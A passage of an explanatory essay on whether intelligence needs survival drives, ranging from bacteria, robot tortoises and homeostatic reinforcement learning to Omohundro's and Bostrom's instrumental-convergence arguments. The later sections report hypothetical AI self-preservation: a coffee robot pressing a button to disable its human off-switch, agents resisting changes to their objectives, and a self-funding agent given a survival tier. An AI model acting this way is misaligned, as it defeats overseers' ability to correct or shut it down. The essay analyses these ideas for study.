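# Does Intelligence Require Survival Drives and a Hunger for Resources?

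## How does needing energy differ from wanting to survive?

"Need", "want" and "hunger" nearly coincide in a healthy animal but can refer to quite separate things in a machine, which causes some of the confusion about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) would have survival drives. Until people built computers, every intelligent thing they knew of was also alive. Animals find food, avoid danger and fight over territory, and the cleverer species do these things in more elaborate ways. Many people therefore expect an AI as capable as a person to try to preserve itself, gather energy and hardware, and push rivals aside. Researchers who fear catastrophe from AI often cite self-preservation and the pursuit of resources among their reasons, so it matters whether these drives have to accompany intelligence.

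A *resource requirement* is what a system must receive in order to run, whether or not it has any information about that requirement. A computer program requires electricity, working hardware and *compute*, which is processing capacity, measured in operations or in chips and running time. Philosophers disagree about how much a statement of need implies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Brian Barry held that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so the only interesting questions concern Y. David Wiggins replied that for basic human needs, the word's meaning already includes the purpose of avoiding harm. Barry's reading is safer for machines. A car needs petrol in order to move, but we don't infer from this that it wants to move.

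A *survival drive* is a lasting tendency to keep oneself in existence, whatever the task. A delivery robot that recharges before each delivery but lets its battery run flat once the deliveries are over has no survival drive in this sense.

*Homeostasis* is somewhere between needing energy and wanting to survive. It means keeping internal variables, such as temperature or stored energy, within the range a system needs to keep functioning. It usually works by negative feedback, in which a response counteracts the disturbance that triggered it. For example, a rise in body temperature triggers sweating, which brings the temperature down again, as Sarosiek (2024) explains in *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence*. Homeostasis can keep a creature alive without the creature wanting anything. The human body, for instance, regulates blood acidity even in people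 who don't know that it does.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes an agent, roughly, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A *final goal* is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Survival can be either. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different final goals would all make survival and resources worth pursuing.

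### A bacterium, a robot tortoise, a chess program and a language-model agent

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, needs energy and building material. It swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. Its sensing machinery compares the current concentration of an attractive chemical with the concentration a moment earlier. The cell keeps running while the concentration rises and tumbles otherwise, so it moves unevenly towards the source.

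In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler found that bacteria's attraction to a chemical mostly did not depend on its food value, even though the behaviour looks like hunger. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) lists the results. The bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not digest and ignored others that they digested extensively. Certain mutants were no longer attracted to a chemical but could still live on it. This evidence suggests that the cell responds to a molecule's shape, which usually goes along with food value.

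Later findings complicate this picture. Other researchers saw *E. coli* move towards glycerol, a food that had failed to attract Adler's bacteria at similar concentrations. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the digestion of one attractant abolishes the attraction to that chemical alone, so the cell's metabolism does help steer it. Egbert and colleagues simulated a simpler creature with no special sensors. Its chance of tumbling rises with the concentration of a product of its metabolism, so it stays put when well fed and moves off when supplies run low. The list of chemicals that *E. coli* is known to respond to is also incomplete, and Shah, Xu and Sourjik (2025) added a new class to it in *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides*. None of these mechanisms requires the cell to represent its own continued existence.

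The robot tortoises of William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, come closer to the popular picture of a machine that looks after itself. Walter showed the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. Each had one photoelectric cell for an eye, a shell that closed a switch when it touched something, and two vacuum tubes to amplify the signals. The robots moved toward moderate light and away from very bright light. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* tells the familiar story that the tortoises danced near a lighted recharging hutch until their batteries ran low, and then went in.

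In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland (2003) worked out from Walter's papers how the tortoise was supposed to recharge itself. A 20-watt lamp stood in the hutch beside the charger. With a fresh battery the amplifiers were strong, the lamp registered as too bright, and the tortoise veered away. As the battery drained, the amplifiers weakened, the same lamp fell below the threshold for avoidance, and the tortoise drove straight in. The charger then held it still until the battery was full, after which the lamp repelled it again. This scheme needed no battery gauge or record of where electricity came from, because low charge changed the robot's response to light and Walter had put a light next to the charger. If the lamp had been in another room, a tortoise running low would have driven to the lamp and run out of charge there.

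It is doubtful whether the scheme worked. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but Holland found no record of a complete cycle of running down, recharging and leaving. Walter thought that most of the robots, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp set fire to the first hutch, and nobody fitted a charging system to the second.

A chess program can play far better than any human without containing any information about the processor and electricity it needs. It represents the chessboard. In the classic design, it looks ahead through sequences of moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. The safety of its king weighs heavily in the scoring, and it may ration the time on its clock, so within the game it shows something like self-defence and thrift. But its search doesn't include the possibility of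 someone unplugging the computer, so it cannot favour moves that would prevent this.

A *language-model agent* is harder to classify. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The model chooses actions in a loop, using tools or making moves in a simulated world. In Tarsney's description, a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding system carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. This agent too needs chips and electricity. The model can represent almost anything that people write about, including its own shutdown, but it has live information about its own limits only if somebody supplies it.

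Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents this in some detail for developers. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, just two of its older models automatically receive a running count of how much room remains in their working memory. For many of the others, a developer can switch on a countdown of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a model with 100,000 tokens to spend on a security audit. It looks up the software's dependencies, searches the code, writes its report and stops with about 81,000 tokens unspent. When a budget does run low, the intended behaviour is to summarise the findings and finish gracefully. An animal with a dwindling food supply looks for more food; this agent wraps up. (The countdown is only a signal about the job, though. It carries no information about electricity, and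 the model may overrun it to complete an action that would be awkward to interrupt.)

Other developers have put the same sort of model in a different loop. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source project from 2026, is an agent that has to pay for its own compute. On every turn, the model receives its credit balance and its "survival tier". As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. In the "critical" tier it looks for any way to earn money, and at zero it stops. A written constitution ranks avoiding harm to people above staying in operation. Christopher (2026) notes in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the design goal is survival rather than task completion, and that nobody has yet verified that the supporting service works at any meaningful scale. If the agent behaves as its makers describe, it has a survival drive by the definition above,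 which they wrote into its instructions and accounting. Conway Research offers its agents Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, general-purpose models that do other people's work without such instructions. Experiments would be needed to show whether training leaves a similar drive in the models themselves.

| System | Needs in order to run | Has information about | Acts to obtain | When the supply stops |
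|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Energy and building material | Nearby chemicals and, on later evidence, its own metabolism | Higher concentrations of attractants | It starves and its structure breaks down |
| Walter's tortoise | A charged battery | Light and touch | Moderate light | It stands still until someone charges it |
| Chess program | A processor and electricity | The board and the clock | Winning positions | The game halts and the program stays on disk |
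| Language-model agent | Chips and electricity | Its text, including any budget a developer shows it | Whatever its instructions and training favour | The run halts; the model and any saved text remain |

### Need without want, and want without need

People often want what they do not need, and may fail to want what they do need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the eating habits of young children as an example. The systems in the table also show a difference between needing and wanting, if "want" means only what a system acts to obtain. The chess program needs energy but does not act to obtain it. The same is true of a language-model agent on an ordinary coding job, as far as its instructions go, because they do not tell it to secure the electricity it depends on.

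A system can also seek something that does not meet its need for energy. Adler's bacteria swim towards a chemical they cannot eat, and Walter's robot tortoises behaved in a similar way. To demonstrate what Walter called free will, the tortoise Elsie started at equal distances from two candles, went to one and then crossed to the other. These trips used energy, and the candles could not recharge its batteries. Holland quotes a commentary from Walter's institute, which says that the creature keeps circling between the two candles until something else attracts it or "it perishes for want of nourishment".

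A data centre's electricity use is therefore no evidence that the models running there want electricity. A system that needs few resources may also still seek many. An agent instructed to acquire as many servers as possible, for example, would keep acquiring them long after it had enough to run on.

### Death, pausing and copying

Animals have good reason to treat the need for food as urgent. Egbert and colleagues describe metabolism as an organisation that matter and energy flow through, and that ceases to exist if the supply fails for long enough. A cell uses energy to turn material into the structures that capture more energy. Starvation therefore destroys the structures an animal needs to use food, so restoring the supply after it has died does not bring it back.

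Software can stop running and remain intact. A trained language model is a file of numbers, and a power cut that halts the program leaves the file on the disk. Its owners can copy the file to another building and start it there, or run a thousand instances at once. A task in progress can also resume after an interruption. In Anthropic's audit example, the model requests a tool and stops. The developer's program runs the tool and sends back the whole conversation with the result appended, and the model continues from that text. If the developer waited a week before sending it, the model would receive the same text, which need not show the delay.

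An AI model can be retired on one platform and still run on another. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the platforms it operates itself, but partner companies that offer the model set their own retirement dates.

The contrast between organisms and software has exceptions. Laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them years later. The tortoises, which had bodies but no metabolism, resemble software here. Two from the 1951 batch survive in museums, and in 1996 engineers in Bristol used one as the pattern for two working replicas. Software can also be lost for good if someone erases the last copy of the model or the only record of what an agent was doing. When Conway Research labels an agent with no credit "dead", the agent's loop has stopped, but someone may be able to restart it if the files were kept.

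"Survival" is ambiguous for a machine in a way that it rarely is for a dog, because what persists might be the running process, the record of its work, the model file or the goal. A system trying to preserve its model file would have no reason to resist a pause if the file was safe, but a system trying to continue its current run would. An agent with neither aim still gets nothing done while it is switched off, which may matter a lot if its task has a deadline.

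### Three claims inside the popular idea

The popular idea combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that intelligence requires a survival drive. Sarosiek defends a related claim, that homeostatic processes are the basis of intelligence in living things and could be a foundation for adaptive AI. A single intelligent system without a survival drive would refute the claim that intelligence requires one. The chess program is a candidate, but a defender can answer that it is too narrow to count. Language models are much broader, but the defender can reply that they got their intelligence from the writing of people who did have a survival drive.

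Another claim is that a survival drive brings hunger for resources. A weak version is close to obvious, since anything that tries to keep running will try to secure what it runs on. The worrying version is that this hunger has no natural limit, which requires a further argument, perhaps from uncertainty about future supplies or the presence of rivals. Walter's tortoise had a limit built into its design, so it left its hutch once its battery was full. Refuting the claim would not show that machines won't seek resources, either. Tarsney lists resources among the instrumental goals that researchers expect agents to pursue, and an agent could gather them for its task with no interest in its own survival.

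The last claim is that success requires being the *dominant competitor*, the system that holds its place by beating rivals to resources or control (popularly, the "alpha"). The tortoises are an early example of competition between machines. The commentary from Walter's institute describes two of them circling in the dark, each attracted by the other's headlamp, until someone lit the feeding hutch and they began a "ruthless competition" for the entrance. Holland distrusts this description because the candles the robots carried for the photograph probably helped draw them together. Even if the description is accurate, neither machine needed a wish to dominate, since they would have got in each other's way just by heading for the same lamp.

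## Does intelligence depend on having a life to preserve?

The best-developed argument that intelligence requires a survival drive comes from philosophers and biologists who asked how living things make sense of their surroundings. The philosopher Hans Jonas began with metabolism. A living body constantly replaces its matter, and it remains the same body only by doing so. Unlike a stone, it must keep working to continue existing. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote Jonas's suggestion that mortality is the "narrow door" through which value entered an indifferent universe.

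Weber and Varela combined this idea with a theory that Varela had developed in Chile in the early 1970s with another biologist, Humberto Maturana. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that keep those processes going and separate the system from its surroundings. In a cell, the metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. Such a system can fail, so some changes around it help it to continue and others threaten it. Weber and Varela conclude that these changes are good or bad for the cell itself, whether or not anyone observes them. On this view, meaning began with organisms that could die. Sucrose, for example, is only a molecule until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive, which makes it food.

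Thompson (2011), a philosopher in the same tradition, thinks self-production alone is not enough. A cell that only produces itself until it breaks down is either working or not, and nothing makes one working state better than another. Thompson therefore adds Ezequiel Di Paolo's condition of *adaptivity*, which requires the system to register whether its conditions are getting better or worse and regulate itself accordingly.

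Barrett questions whether the precariousness of living things is enough to show that they value their lives. A candle flame is also precarious, since it lasts only while it draws in wax and air, yet few people would say that going out is bad for the flame. Di Paolo's condition, that a system must monitor and correct its own state, excludes the flame. But machines can do this too, so the argument still needs a reason why the monitoring has to come with self-production.

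The bacterium is also an awkward example because *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest. This attraction presumably comes from the species' evolutionary history and not from any benefit to the cell. If evolution can give a creature preferences that do not help it survive, a designer or a training process might give preferences to a machine that is not alive.

Even if the argument succeeds, it explains only why things matter to a bacterium, which is not an intelligent organism. It would show that a machine needs a survival drive to think as well as a person only if advanced thinking still depends on having a life to preserve.

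### Machines that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) object that engineers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a "meta-goal" of its own. They reason, as quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, that high-level cognition grew out of resources that organisms first used for homeostasis.

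People keep today's robots at the right temperature and voltage, so the robots do not have to do this themselves. Man and Damasio would build robots from soft materials threaded with sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin as a threat. The robot could then learn to connect what it sees with what happens to its body, and might find solutions that no programmer had foreseen. Man and Damasio recognise that people may worry about robots that protect themselves. As a safeguard, they propose linking the robot's feelings to those of others and giving it two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy".

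The idea of a self-stabilising machine goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Ashby's "homeostat" altered its own settings after a disturbance until it was stable again. Sarosiek recounts that Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities on which a system's functioning depends. Man and his co-workers later complained that many designers had merely labelled certain numbers "homeostatic" and written programs to keep them in range, even though the programs worked just as well when those numbers strayed.

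Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to make a neural network depend on its own accuracy. The network sorts pictures of handwritten digits, and the digits affect its *learning rate*, which sets how far each new example changes what it has learned. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, for instance every 100 images, the network tests the changed rate against the current one on the images it has just seen. It "ingests" the digit if the change would make it more accurate, and otherwise rejects it. Meanwhile, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a 0 might count as a 9, for example.

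Over 20 repetitions, a network with a fixed learning rate did best when the labels didn't change. The homeostatic network did only slightly worse with up to about ten label swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network raised its learning rate during periods of rapid change but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have hurt its accuracy once change slowed.

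Man and colleagues credit the network's vulnerability for this, but their design does not isolate it. The network adapted by testing alternative learning rates and adopting the better ones, which an engineer could program without making the network vulnerable. The network's vulnerability is also doubtful. In the published pseudocode, the network's guess at the digit determines the change it receives, so a wrong guess does it no direct harm. The control networks had either a fixed learning rate or one that changed at random, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with Adam, a standard technique that adjusts its own step sizes. The experiment shows that a network that tunes its own learning can cope with rapid change, but it leaves open whether having needs contributed to that ability.

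### From vulnerability to care, step by step

Damasio also contributed to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October and is the fullest recent argument that intelligence depends on having a life to preserve. The paper makes a theoretical argument, with no experiment of its own, in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

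The argument starts from the fact that an embodied agent is part of its environment. Its sensors, its limbs and the machinery that selects its actions are physical, so the environment can alter them. Agents are exposed to such changes to different degrees. Events inside a simulated game usually cannot blind the program that plays it, whereas a robot can lose a camera.

The environment can also put the agent into a *terminal state*, in which nothing the agent does makes any further difference. An outsider might still repair the agent, but Christov-Moore and colleagues count the state as terminal because the agent cannot get out of it unaided. Physical order decays unless something uses energy to restore it, so an agent that does nothing drifts towards such states. The argument so far rests on definitions and ordinary physics, so it needs no experiment.

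They then infer a *homeostatic drive*. A self-maintaining agent in such a world, they write, "will be forced to act" in ways that reduce the risk of a terminal state. For AI this seems the least secure step, because somebody else can do the maintenance that decay makes necessary. A car wears out too, but its owner can keep it running by having it serviced, and the car needs no drive to preserve itself. Technicians do the same for the computers that run language models.

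The next link is *empowerment*, an agent's capacity to influence the variety of future states it can reach. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They defined it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what its sensors later register:

*empowerment = max I(A; S′)*

Here *A* is the agent's action, *S′* is its later observation, and *I* is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A robot at a crossroads where four roads lead to recognisably different places has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A robot in a locked cell where every action has the same result has an empowerment of 0, and so does an agent in a terminal state. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent trying to last a long time in an unpredictable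 world should keep its empowerment high, because more options mean more ways out of trouble.

Their evidence for this step includes simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, whose agents maximise the variety of their own future paths and get no reward for staying alive. The agents moved directly to food when their energy was low and explored otherwise. However, these simulations show that a preference for options can produce survival behaviour, while the argument requires that the need to survive produces a preference for options. A creature can also survive by giving up options, as a barnacle does when it cements itself to a rock for life.

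They argue that empowerment leads to *generalisation*, the ability to cope with situations unlike those in which one learned. In their view, controlling the distant future requires knowing what causes what, and this knowledge transfers to new situations better than habits tied to one task. The argument is plausible, but it has not been tested on mortal agents. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that used their internal body state to select their behaviour outperformed other designs, by a larger margin in more complex environments. The experiment compared control designs and did not test whether being able to die makes a difference.

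Finally, an agent may come to care for others because they can expand or limit what it can do. Two people can lift a log that neither could move alone, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to keep its partners able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent controls even its own body imperfectly, so it has no sharp boundary between itself and a reliable partner and may come to look after the partner as part of itself.

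Christov-Moore and colleagues grant that an agent could instead gain options by restricting others, but call this "frequently maladaptive" in open-ended worlds. That depends on how much the agent needs the others. An AI that could replace its human partners with copies of itself would lose much of this reason for looking after them. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

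### What happens when learning systems have needs

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes parts of this argument testable. The designer chooses some internal variables for the agent to regulate. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests energy, heat and strain on the motors, among others, with a weight that sets how much they count against the agent's task. A common form of reward, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, uses a *drive*, D, that measures how far the variables are from their targets:

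*reward = D before the action − D after it*

Eating when hungry lowers D and brings a reward, but eating when full does neither. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) uses a different reward rule in its simulated landscape, ForageWorld. An agent there earns reward only while its health, food, drink and energy all stay above half, so it has a reason to keep a reserve but earns nothing extra for filling up.

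Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used the drive-based reward to test when agents with needs of their own help each other. Their simplest experiment imitates one in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other source. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a one in ten chance of dropping at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The agent with the food rarely passed any, even when it could observe its partner's energy. It learned to share only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own.

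In a larger version, the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares and learn to read its partner's state from an outward signal. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent could only read the signal, and more than 2,100 when the partner's need also counted as the agent's own.

Christov-Moore and colleagues describe this work as the most directly relevant to their account of care. But it suggests that the care came from the link the researchers had built between the two drives, since having needs of its own did not lead the agent to share. This is not a decisive test of whether self-interest could lead to care, because an agent that had just eaten lost little reward when its partner's starvation stopped the run. The rewards over a whole run add up to D at the start minus D at the end, since the intermediate values cancel.

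The same cancellation limits how much reward an agent can get from relieving its needs. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) investigated whether this limit keeps an agent working on its task. The agents lived in a small grid world, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three artificial needs, for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and D was the sum of their squares. D began at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and no agent could get more reward than that from relieving its needs. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by solving the task.

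Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action but in 2 of 80 with it. Their behaviour with the reset stayed close to random. In another task, adding the reset reduced successes from 20 out of 20 to none. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in every run.

The best strategy was to reset once or twice and still go for the goal, so the reward did not favour giving up. The agents failed because of how a standard learning algorithm responded to that reward. Still, the needs did little for the agents' competence. They gave no advantage in exploration once Metoyer controlled for the subgoal rewards that came with them. In one comparison, agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, against 1 of 20 for agents that could reset their needs.

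Someone who shares Man and Damasio's view could fairly reply that these needs were only numbers with labels, and that an agent came to no harm by neglecting them. Metoyer's result counts against the idea that any sort of need makes a learner more capable, but it is weaker evidence about whether real vulnerability does.

A better test would compare two otherwise identical agents, only one of which becomes weaker when its energy runs low. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which predators and prey would spend energy on every action and regain it by eating, with no direct reward for food. A comparison version would switch off the effect of energy on their actions. The comparison matters because a predator might chase prey for reasons unrelated to keeping up its energy.

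### Intelligence without the old brain

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the brain-inspired AI company Numenta, argues that intelligence and survival drives come from different parts of the human brain. The neocortex models the world, including what a coffee cup feels like and what a traffic signal means. Hunger, sexual desire and the fear of death come from older parts, which Hawkins calls the "old brain". According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins told the podcaster Sam Harris that machines would receive only the parts of the brain that people chose to give them. Hawkins compared such a machine to a map, which people can use for many purposes, according to Summify.

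Unlike a map, however, a learning machine has to decide where to look next, so it needs some basis for choosing what to attend to and which actions to try. According to notes on Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*, intelligence alone has no goals, so a useful machine would also need a motivational system. In Shortform's summary of the book, engineers could omit functions such as survival instincts and emotions or replace them with an equivalent. Hawkins can therefore agree with Man and Damasio that a capable agent needs goals, but they disagree over whether self-preservation has to be one of them.

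The general-purpose models of 2026 are stronger evidence for Hawkins's side than the anatomy of the brain. They have no metabolism, and switching them off does them no damage, yet they hold conversations, write software and do original mathematics. Their mathematics includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and the model had no earlier proof to copy.

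Such results also weaken a premise of the argument that intelligence depends on having a life to preserve. Christov-Moore and colleagues wrote that poor generalisation had limited AI to tasks that were fairly short or differed little from its training. Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument is still stronger for the disaster sites and space missions they have in mind, because a machine there may have to cope with damage on its own.

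Hawkins did not have language models in mind as examples of intelligence. Kirkus Reviews (2020) quotes his book, "Nothing we call AI today is intelligent", and gives as one reason that computers do a single thing while people can learn to do practically anything. That reason is much weaker now that one model does many kinds of work. Hawkins also held that computers lacked the brain's way of modelling the world, and a model's ability to do many kinds of work does not show whether it has an equivalent.

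### Borrowed goals and missing autonomy

Language models owe their abilities and goals to people who had lives to preserve, as defenders of the survival view can point out. The models learned from human writing, and they usually work on problems that people choose. But a system can pursue a borrowed goal very well. On Hawkins's account, even the human neocortex gets its goals from older parts of the brain, so if borrowed goals ruled out intelligence, the neocortex would not be intelligent either. Defenders may reply that both parts of the brain belong to one body, whose survival depends on the result. That affects who bears the consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't point to any problem that a language model would be unable to solve.

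The point about borrowed knowledge is stronger. Nobody has shown that a system can become broadly intelligent without learning from material that living creatures produced. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, but people still supplied the rules and the aim of winning. Perhaps intelligence had to begin with creatures that struggled to stay alive, but later systems would not need to share that struggle.

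Another reply is that language models lack autonomy. In the everyday sense, autonomy means working without supervision. Models have it in varying degrees, and developers can increase it by running a model in a loop and leaving it alone, as Conway Research does with its self-funding agents. Jonas's successors mean something more demanding. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace their idea of autonomy to the theory of self-producing systems, although they describe later versions as extensions of that theory and perhaps departures from it. A language model is not autonomous in the original sense of producing itself, because its calculations do not rebuild the chips that perform them. But this follows from what a language model is, and to count it against the model's intelligence, someone would have to show that systems of this kind fail at something self-producing systems can do.

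Without such a failure as evidence, the reply redefines "intelligence." Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose 2007 paper Man and Damasio cite, define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, skill at staying alive counts toward intelligence when dying would prevent an agent from achieving its goal, but the agent does not have to value survival for its own sake. One could instead reserve the word for agents that have a stake of their own in what happens. That would mark a real difference between a dog and a chess program, but it would also make "intelligence requires a survival drive" true by definition. The claim would then be no evidence about whether a machine without the drive could run a company or design a weapon. Whether such a machine could feel anything is a separate question.

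The survival view makes a testable prediction about machines beyond the reach of human help. A robot on a distant moon has to save power, notice wear and avoid crevasses to achieve anything. If Man and Damasio are right, a robot that learns from its own damage should outlast one that follows a fixed list of precautions. Even then, the robot that learns could stop looking after itself when its mission ends, like the delivery robot that stops recharging after its last delivery.

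## Would an AI without a survival drive still seek to survive and gather resources?

An agent that doesn't value its own existence could still try to keep running, because it can't finish its work once somebody has switched it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built a general argument on this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He warns that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm unless its designers take great care.

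Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that a carelessly designed chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro summarizes the reasoning by saying that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play while switched off. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, but some adults at lectures reacted by screaming angrily.

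Ordinary chess programs don't behave this way, because they search only through moves on the board. The robot in Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) has a broader goal. Its *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, rewards winning as many games as possible. Anything that affects the number of wins therefore matters to its plans, including whether it gets unplugged and how much computing power it has. Omohundro thinks the same holds for most goals, since they require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually help achieve them.

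Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. But they are instrumental goals, not survival drives, so an agent that only wanted good chess to be played would have no reason to stop its owners from scrapping it in favour of a stronger player.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, divided the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we can infer little about a machine's aims from its abilities. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with many different final goals would probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which we can therefore predict. Bostrom's list of these goals includes self-preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. It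 also includes keeping one's present goals, because an agent that wants to make paperclips will probably make fewer if it stops wanting to.

We might foresee that a capable agent will gather resources without knowing how. Some people object that nobody can predict what a mind far cleverer than ours would do, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) answer in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that this depends on what one tries to predict. For example, someone who plays against a very strong chess program can't foresee its next move but can be confident of losing.

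### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to stay alive even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. In 2019 Russell defended this point in a Facebook thread with the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

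Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in an opinion piece that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell replied with a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from delivering coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of interruption is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is better however small the chance of interruption, because only delivering the coffee is rewarded.

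Zador questioned whether a real robot would ever face this choice, since attacking people risks retaliation. In the example above, if pressing the button carried a 2% chance of ruining the errand, the robot would do better not to press it. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

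LeCun first replied that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is right for an errand with a clear end, but it applies less well to an ongoing job, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee.

LeCun also thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, or no means of adding them later. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he argued, but carmakers include brakes. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, used to maximise clicks but had stopped several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a bad effect and correcting it.

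Both readings fit the facts, but the click-maximising software could not oppose the correction, and a capable agent might. An agent whose only goal is coffee, for example, has a reason to prevent its owners from adding a term to its objective that would mean less coffee. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify their objectives directly, but engineers can do this only if the machines don't prevent it.

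LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as people are vulnerable to viruses far less intelligent than they are. A second machine built solely to neutralise the first would, in LeCun's view, win if it had similar computing resources. Bengio took Russell to be worried that such defending machines might have bad objectives of their own, as well as weapons. LeCun also held that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, citing as evidence that orangutans, which LeCun described as non-social, don't try to dominate.

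In 2019, LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that systems which invented new strategies did so only in games and simple simulations. This point is now out of date because language-model agents invent them in the real world too.

Bengio concluded that the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' objectives right, but Russell would not. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner complained that nobody in the thread had asked the right question: how likely is it, given a particular environment and some beliefs about what the agent's objective might be, that seeking power is the best strategy, or that an agent learns to seek it?

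### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares took a step towards an answer with a mathematical model of an agent that can draw resources from different parts of the world. The model divides the universe into separate regions, and each region's state changes according to what the agent does there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent has one common stock, so it can use resources from one region in another. Resources can include technology as well as energy and matter.

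The agent cares about how every region ends up, and it adds the values together:

*total utility = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)*

Here *sᵢ* is the final state of region *i*, and *Uᵢ* is the value the agent puts on that state. The agent picks the plan with the highest total value. It is *indifferent* to a region if *Uᵢ* is the same for every state the region could end up in, such as a forest or a car park.

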